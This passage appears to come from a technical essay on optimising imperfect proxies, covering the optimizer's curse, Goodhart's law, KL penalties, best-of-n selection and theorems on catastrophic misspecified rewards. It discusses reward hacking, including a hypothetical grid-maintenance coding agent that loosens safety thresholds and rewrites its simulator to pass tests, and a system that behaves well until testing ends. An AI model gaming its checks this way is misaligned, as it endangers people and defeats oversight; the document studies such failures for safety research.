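Fulfilling an aspiration also doesn't limit harms that the measured quantities leave out. An aspiration usually leaves the agent some freedom in how to fulfil it, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to favour cautious actions, according to additional safety criteria that they describe as heuristic. A quantilizer's bound applies to hidden costs of any form, but the designer must first find a distribution of actions that rarely cause them.

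## Picking the highest of many imperfect scores

A quantilizer guards against hidden harm that any action could cause. A more ordinary problem is that many scores are estimates, some too high and some too low. Even if the errors cancel out on average, the option with the highest score tends to be overrated, because an option is more likely to come first if its score is too high. This overestimate tends to grow with the number of options.

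Often this affects only how much to expect from the highest-scoring option. But sometimes a very high score is mainly a sign of a large error, and an agent does better by stopping short of the maximum.

### Why the winner disappoints

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) works through their examples. Suppose three projects are all truly worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the project that looks best will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten projects the average shortfall is 1.54, and with 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

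The proof takes one line. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and k the option that is truly best. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(k) ≥ V(k) − μ(k).

The first step holds because no true value is above μ(k), and the second because no estimate is above V(w). If the estimates are unbiased, the right side averages 0, so the winner's estimate can't be too low on average and will usually be too high.

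The curse is weaker when the options differ in value. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the average disappointment 0.22 in the original paper. Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption and always err together, this falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

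A choice can be good even when the estimate behind it is misleading. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the regret of having picked the wrong option, and shows that the best correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker. With three equally good projects, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, but the regret is 0 because no project was better. A company needs to correct the estimate if it is setting a budget, but may not need to if it only wants the best project.

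### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 / (1 + (σₑ/σₜ)²).

Here m is the prior mean, σₜ the standard deviation of the true values and σₑ that of the errors. titotal's February 2026 essay *The best cause will disappoint you* applies this correction to 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects have a mean of 0 lives saved per million dollars and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the uncorrected estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high, while the corrected estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

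The correction keeps the charities in the same order because it multiplies every estimate by 0.8 and adds the same constant (here 0). When all the errors are equally large, the charity with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true effect. The optimizer's curse alone is therefore not an argument against maximising.

Correcting the estimates can change their order when some are much less reliable than others. In a second simulation, titotal made half of the charities "speculative", with errors four times as large. The speculative charities have an α of 0.2, so one needs an estimate four times as high to rank level with a better-understood charity. A donor who picked the highest raw estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Picking the highest corrected estimate saved even more, and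 chose a well-understood charity 90% of the time.

So maximising the raw estimate can be a mistake, but the solution is to maximise a better estimate rather than choose at random. A better estimate needs a prior, which is hard to find. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, and titotal points out that nobody observes the true effects or the errors separately. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, makes no explicit correction for the optimiser's curse. It does multiply its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence for their main benefit comes from one experiment. Correcting for the curse as well might count the same doubt twice.

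### When a very high score is a bad sign

When errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. This can fail if large errors are more common than large true values. Suppose 99% of the errors for titotal's charities still have a standard deviation of 50, but 1% come from blunders such as a misplaced decimal point and have a standard deviation of 1,000.

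| Estimated lives saved | Chance that the estimate is a blunder | Expected true number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 159 |
| 300 | 4% | 231 |
| 350 | 12% | 246 |
| 400 | 38% | 198 |
| 500 | 96% | 22 |

A donor should prefer a charity with an estimate of 350 to one with an estimate of 500. A true effect of 500 would be five standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is much more likely to be a blunder. If the donor knows how common blunders are, choosing between the charities is still an ordinary expected utility calculation with a definite answer. A donor who doesn't know, and picks the charity with the estimate of 500, makes a mistake.

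The general condition concerns how fast the probability of extreme values shrinks in the *tails* of the two distributions. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if that probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two heavy-tailed numbers is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this to analyse Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. They treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error, keep only the options that score in the top fraction α, and ask whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among those options. They call the result *weak* Goodhart if the correlation shrinks to zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* Goodhart if it becomes negative,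 which makes further selection harmful.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, it can become negative quite early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with these heavier-tailed errors, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation before any selection. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping almost half of the options. With 0.99, it means keeping at least 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their rough limit is exp(−1/(2(1/ρ² − 1))), which at a correlation of 0.99 allows selecting about one option in 50 billion. Whether a given correlation on ordinary data is high enough can therefore depend on errors that are too rare to affect it much.

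If the error is independent of the true value, extreme selection does no worse than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the options scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because selection then finds only large errors.

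A worse result requires the error to depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and the options with the lowest goal values are the most likely to have huge errors. The expected goal of options whose measure exceeds a threshold m approaches (η/m)^(b−1) as m rises, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b gives the error a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b = 3 and about 0.001 if b = 4. The lighter tail is worse here because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a low goal.

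They also show that dependence does less damage when both quantities are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and their covariance be c. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the factor is 0.8, the same as titotal's. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades. But if the errors are larger than the true values and have a strong negative correlation with them, for example with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25. Higher scores then go with lower values of the goal, even without heavy tails.

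### Why a KL penalty may not help

Language model developers know that their learned rewards contain errors, and they usually guard against these errors with a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the trained model close to a base model, whose outputs resemble those used to train the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this protection can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the base model produces an output with a score of 1,000 once in a million tries, and one with a score of 100,000 once in 10 billion. Almost all its other scores are near 0. A new policy could raise the average score by about 10 by producing the first output 1% of the time, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.08. Producing the second output once in 10,000 tries would give the same increase with a divergence of only about 0.0013. If the tail is heavy enough, then for any average score and any positive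 KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. When the divergence is tiny, the policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, so if true utility has a light tail, it is no more useful than the base model.

The earlier guarantee for KL penalties doesn't cover this case. It requires the average of exp(Δ/β) under the base policy to be at most 1, where Δ is the amount of overrating, and that average is infinite for every β when Δ is heavy-tailed.

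Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, gradually weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models probably violate it. They also note that only some high-scoring policies are dangerous, so the outcome depends on which high-scoring policy training finds. The problem does not arise if the reward has an upper limit.

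To see which case applies in practice, they looked at two reward models that scored reasonably well on a standard test. They gave both models 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and gave the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 shorter texts written by a chatbot. Starling's rewards for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and the smaller model's rewards for the random strings did too. Starling's rewards for the random strings were ambiguous.

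Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, using a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best text scored only about 2 points above the chatbot's average, and the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. For the chatbot to produce it 1% of the time, the KL divergence would have to be about 13, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but it concerns the rewards rather than the errors in them, and both models are small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

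### More pressure on three outputs

Overoptimisation doesn't require infinite tails. Suppose a language model has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly but slightly overrates the rare flawed one. Training with a KL penalty of weight β again produces the softmax policy. Let λ = 1/β, so a lighter penalty means more pressure.

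| Pressure λ | Chance of the flawed answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the pressure mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which score 0.14 higher. Once the mediocre answers have almost gone, the main way left to raise the average score is to replace the good answer with the flawed one, which scores 0.02 higher. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

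The turning point follows from a short calculation. As λ rises, the probability qᵢ of answer i changes at the rate qᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), where sᵢ is its score and s̄ the current average score. The average true value therefore changes at the rate

Cov(true value, score),

where the covariance is over the answers that the model currently gives. True value rises while the two are positively correlated and peaks when the correlation reaches zero, which happens here at a λ of about 29. A correlation measured on the base model's answers shows only whether the first small increase in pressure will help.

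An agent that maximises the score always gives the flawed answer, which has a true value of 0.4. The best softmax policy gets 0.86. Always giving the good answer would get 0.9, so the randomness adds nothing. The softmax policy does well because it uses the base probabilities, which contain information that the score lacks. A fixed rule could use that information too. For example, picking the highest-scoring answer among those with a base probability of at least 10% would get 0.9. If the rare answer really were the best one, staying close to the base model would only reduce quality.

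Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. For these three answers, the average true value is 0.81 with two samples and peaks at 0.84 with four. It then falls to 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100, because a larger sample is more likely to include the flawed answer. Best-of-n can only return answers that the base model wrote, but this restriction offers little protection when n is large enough.

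### Training, selection and prompting

The best-known early evidence of this pattern in real models comes from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, who called it overoptimisation. As Kwa and colleagues summarise it, the model's true performance starts to fall if training on an imperfect reward lets the KL divergence grow too large.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compares three ways of optimising against a score: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. It describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that more selection can affect true quality in at least four ways. Quality may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A flawed score need not do harm. If it overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, so more selection can't systematically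 lower quality.

Wahi's own comparison is a calculation over five possible outputs, with no new experiments on language models. The base model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The average true reward is therefore about 0.31. Wahi represents training with the softmax policy, selection with best-of-n, and prompting with a narrower family of distributions that can only shift probability in a fixed direction and by a limited amount.

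The first flawed score overrates the two rarest outputs. Training raises the true reward to 0.67, but the reward falls to 0.40 at the highest pressure tested (λ = 20). Selection peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, drops below the base model's level by 100 samples, and eventually approaches 0.10. Prompting ends at 0.60 because its limits keep it from concentrating on the rarest output.

The second score gives 0.9 to the most common output, which is worthless. Training, selection and prompting all lower the true reward from the start, and prompting ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87. The limits that helped with the first score don't protect against an error in scoring an output that the model already produces half the time.

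Real prompts can fail in a similar way. Wahi describes a working system in which an AI judge checked explanations of defects that another model had found. One change to that model's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because it led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects didn't improve.

KL divergence doesn't measure how much a policy exploits errors in the score. In another of Wahi's examples, a base model gives three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the score overrates the second by 1. A policy that gives the first output 70% of the time and the others 15% each has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the base model, but it gives the overrated output less often than the base model does. A policy that gives the overrated output 40% of the time, and the third output less often to compensate,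 has a divergence of only 0.013.

If the errors all lie within a range of width M, a small divergence from the base model limits the damage. Moving to a policy with divergence d can increase the average overrating by at most M√(d/2), which is 0.1 when M = 1 and d = 0.02. Once d reaches 2, the bound adds no information, because the average can't rise by more than M anyway. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and 3.6 for 100, so the bound is useful only when n is small.

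A system can also hedge its selection by drawing fewer candidates, or by choosing among them with softmax probabilities instead of always returning the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tune the strength of the selection using a second, independent reward signal. An independent signal is essential because the original score can keep rising long after quality has peaked. In the three-answer example, people could find that four samples is the right number by rating the returned answers. Rating a few answers from each setting is much easier than writing a score correct for every possible answer.

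Using several AI judges doesn't guarantee independent scores, because they may all favour long answers or familiar phrases. A model optimised against the whole panel can learn to exploit these shared biases. Testing it on new questions doesn't help if the same biased judge marks the answers.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives another reason to prefer selection to training when the goal may change or the learned reward may be wrong. Training on human feedback shifts the model towards one fixed set of priorities, which can amplify errors in the reward and makes the model less useful for other purposes. Gans suggests training a separate model to estimate how likely an output is to be acceptable, and applying preferences afterwards. If showing a bad answer is nine times as harmful as withholding a good one, the system should show only answers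 that are at least 90% likely to be acceptable. If priorities change, engineers can move that threshold without retraining anything. Selection needs more computing for each answer, and it still depends on accurate probability estimates for the answers it favours.

### Does limiting optimisation give up too much?

Limiting optimisation can reduce performance when the errors are well behaved. In titotal's first simulation, picking the top charity saves about 183 lives on average, while picking at random from the top three, as a 0.1-quantilizer would, saves about 150. This 18% loss brings no benefit, because the charity with the highest estimate is the best choice. In the three-answer example, by contrast, full optimisation cuts the true value from 0.86 to 0.4.

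*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a way to change the target of optimisation instead. In *myopic training with approval feedback*, an overseer rewards each step for how sensible it looks, and the agent gets no credit for later results. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Ordinary training gives it a reason to write tests that are easy to cheat. An overseer who judges the tests separately has no reason to reward such tests especially highly, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they make cheating possible. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in 2025 found that this method can prevent multi-step cheating in language model agents, including in this coding task. According to the report, most of the other methods it considers in this area were still untested in frontier systems,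 and only more experiments could show how much performance they give up for safety and whether they can be made competitive. The report also warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a general-purpose system will always have some gap between its training objective and what its developers want. Nobody can measure the tail of that error, because nobody can write down the true goal. Developers therefore can't tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, and going too far could cause an irreversible loss of control. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a firm limit set on principle, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

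The argument is persuasive where a mistake would be irreversible, since an 18% loss is then small compared with the harm it could prevent. But Maier and colleagues' claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default rests on the many ways a proxy can go wrong, and the theorems they cite cover only particular families of distributions. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A developer who can't locate the breaking point also can't know how large a safety margin to leave when setting a limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited degree of optimisation can beat none, but their result doesn't identify where to stop.

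Developers could instead increase the optimisation pressure in small steps and have people rate a fresh sample of outputs after each step. This would find the peak in the three-answer example. It may not always work because, as *Embedded Agency* explains, some failures appear only under strong optimisation, and a system working against its testers has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. The method therefore suits a chatbot, whose developer can restore an earlier version, better than a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

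## A very capable agent with an incomplete description of what is wanted

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises a proxy reward that its designer fixed in advance. They argue that such an agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They prove that some minimum amount is necessary, but whether that minimum is enormous depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

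### Catastrophe on a power grid

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. This increases its reward but also the risk of a huge blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

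They define catastrophe using two baselines, on a scale where the true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from an uninformed policy, one that reflects no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. On the grid, this is roughly the value of how people run it now. A coding agent that acted at random would almost never write a change that the engineers accepted, and a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there.

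The *primordial value* is what the designer gets when a fully capable agent maximises an uninformed reward, such as the output of an untrained network. Such an agent rearranges the world into whatever happens to score highest. Marklund and colleagues assume that nearly all outcomes are worth about 0 to the designer, which puts the primordial value near 0 and far below the contemporary value. A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold between the two.

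The safety of random behaviour is an assumption of the model, and whether it holds depends on what the agent can control. Random edits to code are harmless largely because engineers review them, but random commands sent directly to a power grid's circuit breakers could black out a city.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

Call the threshold V and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If maximising the proxy yields an average true reward of at least V, then the proxy must contain at least

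(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V and the other with probability b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing what is attainable gives no evidence about what is good.

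A simplified version of the proof shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer must write the proxy before anyone knows which group that is. The agent will pick the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. For its choice to be worth 0.5 on average, the outcome with the highest proxy reward must be safe in half of the groups.

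Finding a safe outcome when one in 100 is safe takes about 6.6 bits. Doing so in half the groups takes an average of 3.3 bits per group, but the designer needs about one bit less per group because they don't have to fix in advance which half. That leaves 2.33 bits, the KL factor for V = 0.5 and b = 0.01. The groups are independent, so a million of them need 2.33 million bits. The attainability factor, 1/p, is the length of the contingency plan, because the designer has to provide a safe option for each group that might turn out to be the attainable one.

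### Is that a lot?

A total of 2.33 million bits is 291 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short book. But a person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, which is a large but feasible project. The theorem gives only a minimum, and a real proxy might need far more.

The minimum responds very differently to the two factors, as these examples with a threshold of 0.5 show:

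| Baseline b | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

The minimum depends on the baseline only through a logarithm, so making the baseline ten billion times smaller raises the minimum just eightfold. But the minimum rises a millionfold if outcomes become a million times harder to attain.

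Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for the grid. They treat an outcome as the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A plan that covered millions or billions of outcomes would take millions or billions of terabytes. But this estimate is based on the bits needed to write out one particular outcome. By their own analysis, the KL factor depends on the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which is about seven if one in 100 is safe. It reaches a terabyte only if the safe share is as small as in the last row of the table.

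The safe share might be that small if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since almost all such strings are gibberish. But a short general rule could exclude the gibberish, whereas assuming that rewards are independent implies that no general rule helps.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, learning that a blackout is terrible gives no information about an outcome in which the same blackout starts a second later. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and address it with a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The formula is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

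They argue that this needn't make the minimum much smaller, because a cluster may be just as hard to attain as a single outcome. That is true if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if a cluster contains 10 million outcomes, each attainable with an independent probability of one in a million, then at least one is attainable with probability 0.99995, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. Real clusters presumably lie somewhere between these cases, but some look easy to attain. For example, a capable agent could almost always keep the grid running much as it runs today.

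The agent in the model also ignores useful evidence. It can predict what would happen if it left the grid alone, and the designer expects that to go fairly well. An agent could use both this evidence and its proxy if it treated the proxy as a clue to the true reward, as in inverse reward design, and shared the designer's probabilities. On average, such an agent would never do worse than the contemporary value, because it could choose the policies that achieve that value. The theorem is therefore an argument against maximising a fixed proxy, not against maximising expected utility with a sound prior.

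The designer in the simplified example needs a million-part contingency plan only because the proxy has to be specified before the agent finds out which group is attainable. If the agent could find that out first and then ask, 2.33 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the agent keeps updating its reward through feedback, questions and observation, but they leave open when this would avert catastrophe. The approach would still require people to recognise a bad outcome, including one in which the agent has tampered with the simulator.

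### Some optimisation beats none

A proxy with too little information to be safe can still be useful to a weaker agent. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that follows a softmax policy, with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies as its base and λ as its optimisation pressure. They prove that for any limit on information, however low, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero raise the average true reward above the contemporary value. The main condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. If the limit is below the minimum in the first theorem and that theorem's assumptions also hold, maximising the same proxy without restraint would be catastrophic. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

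The proof constructs a convenient proxy, equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise. A small η keeps the information low. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate of

η × (the variance of true value among the starting policies).

If η is 0.1 and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Because the rate is positive, sufficiently light pressure must help.

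The proof doesn't establish how light the pressure must be or guarantee a gain of any particular size. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true reward. The grid company's proxy may not meet that condition, because loosening the safety thresholds may be the easiest way to reduce the outage count. If policies that improve the proxy tend to do worse on the true reward, even the lightest pressure does harm.

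The gain doesn't require randomness, since a designer who had probabilities for the proxy's errors could again choose a fixed policy at least as good as the random one.

### Leaving out an attribute

Marklund and colleagues study how much a proxy must contain, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when it leaves out something specific. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them.

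The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system shifts resources evenly.

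| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real because revenue and engagement are scarce at first. Later, each extra unit of revenue or engagement is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to produce it, but the proxy keeps rising until no diversity or well-being is left.

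Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The loss depends on how low that minimum is, and here the floor of 0 limits it. True utility can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can drop far enough and if every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition. The result holds for every incomplete list of attributes, but it relies on the competition for resources, because an agent has no reason to destroy something that doesn't get in its way.

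One remedy is to make the agent hold the omitted attributes constant. With a suitable proxy, any increase in the proxy then also increases true utility. This is hard because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has written them down.

People can also keep revising the proxy. At each stage, they tell the agent to pursue the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and they revise the list before it goes out of date. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent may waste resources, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

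Combining the two remedies works best. People name only the attribute worth most at the margin and the one worth least, the agent trades one for the other while holding the rest constant, and the process repeats. In the example, the agent could trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then well-being for engagement until both are at 5. That gives a true utility of 20, the highest possible, even though each proxy included only two of the four attributes.

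### Mistaking a means for an end

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy, and her AI assistant wrongly concludes that she likes the taste of vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing a means with an end in this way can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

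The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads directly back to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of

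ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97

per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because getting there is a sign of progress. An agent that stays there forever has an average proxy reward of 1, while one that keeps returning to the goal has 0.99. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest that any policy can produce.

Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as a blend of a state's reward and its *value*, which also counts the rewards people expect to follow. With these numbers, a blend containing just over 2% value is enough to trap the agent. They find that an environment is this sensitive when the agent can't visit high-reward states often and can easily remain in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself.

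People tend to choose between short sequences of events according to where those events lead, but ordinary reward learning treats each choice as a judgement of the events themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function.

In an earlier study that they cite, an agent trained on learned rewards played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stopped on the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist is rewarded for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because that is a step towards recovery. It might seek that reward again and again rather than cure the patient, since a cure would end the rewards.

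### One bad state among millions

A proxy can agree with human judgement almost everywhere and still be disastrous to maximise, so testing it against that judgement may not reveal the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder, by any method, drives human value to its lowest possible level.

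In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy is wrong about only one setting:

| Switches | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If people consider no state perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong state will provably let some catastrophic proxy through. A system of twenty on-off switches has more than a million states, and the proxy would have to be right about every one to rule out catastrophe. The standard is looser if many states are perfect. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 101, because it has to underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one.

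When states vary continuously, no pass mark is strict enough to rule out a bad proxy. Even if a test requires the proxy to be within a small tolerance of human value on nearly all sampled states, a proxy with a narrow spike at the worst state can pass, because random sampling will almost always miss the spike.

Even a proxy that includes every attribute people care about can weigh them wrongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only omissions, and Neth objected in 2026 that this was too narrow. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. The possible damage is limited in this case because the agent always ends up in a state where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another,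 so human value can't fall below that of the worst such state.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how often training would produce one. The narrow spike is not a natural function to learn. Training may favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and choosing a different language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

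### When maximising a proxy is safe

A three-step argument gives the opposite conclusion under a stronger condition. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π and Ĵ(π) its value under the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than e for any policy. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the proxy and π\* the one that is truly best. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − e ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − e ≥ J(π\*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on errors, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest proxy value. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2e, however capable the agent is and however complicated the true reward is. If e is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.1, so the agent has little to gain from holding back or choosing at random.

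All the disasters above are consistent with this bound, because each involves a large error on some policy. The railway proxy is wrong by 1 about the crash, so 2e is 2 and the bound is useless. In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the intermediate state incurs an error of 2 at every step. That error is small compared with the goal's value of 100, but large compared with the best achievable average, which is only 0.97. The bound permits a loss of 4, and the actual loss is 1.97.

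The condition is hard to establish. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an essay that accompanies the fragility paper, Cross agrees that a uniform limit on errors rules out the worst proxies as the limit shrinks. But Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change in a tiny region can greatly alter the largest error. Tests on samples estimate typical errors rather than the largest one, on which the limit depends. A quantilizer needs only a low average hidden cost under a trusted distribution.

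The bound can be made easier to use. Compared with any familiar policy π₀, such as leaving the grid alone, maximising the proxy loses at most

[Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π₀) − Ĵ(π₀)].

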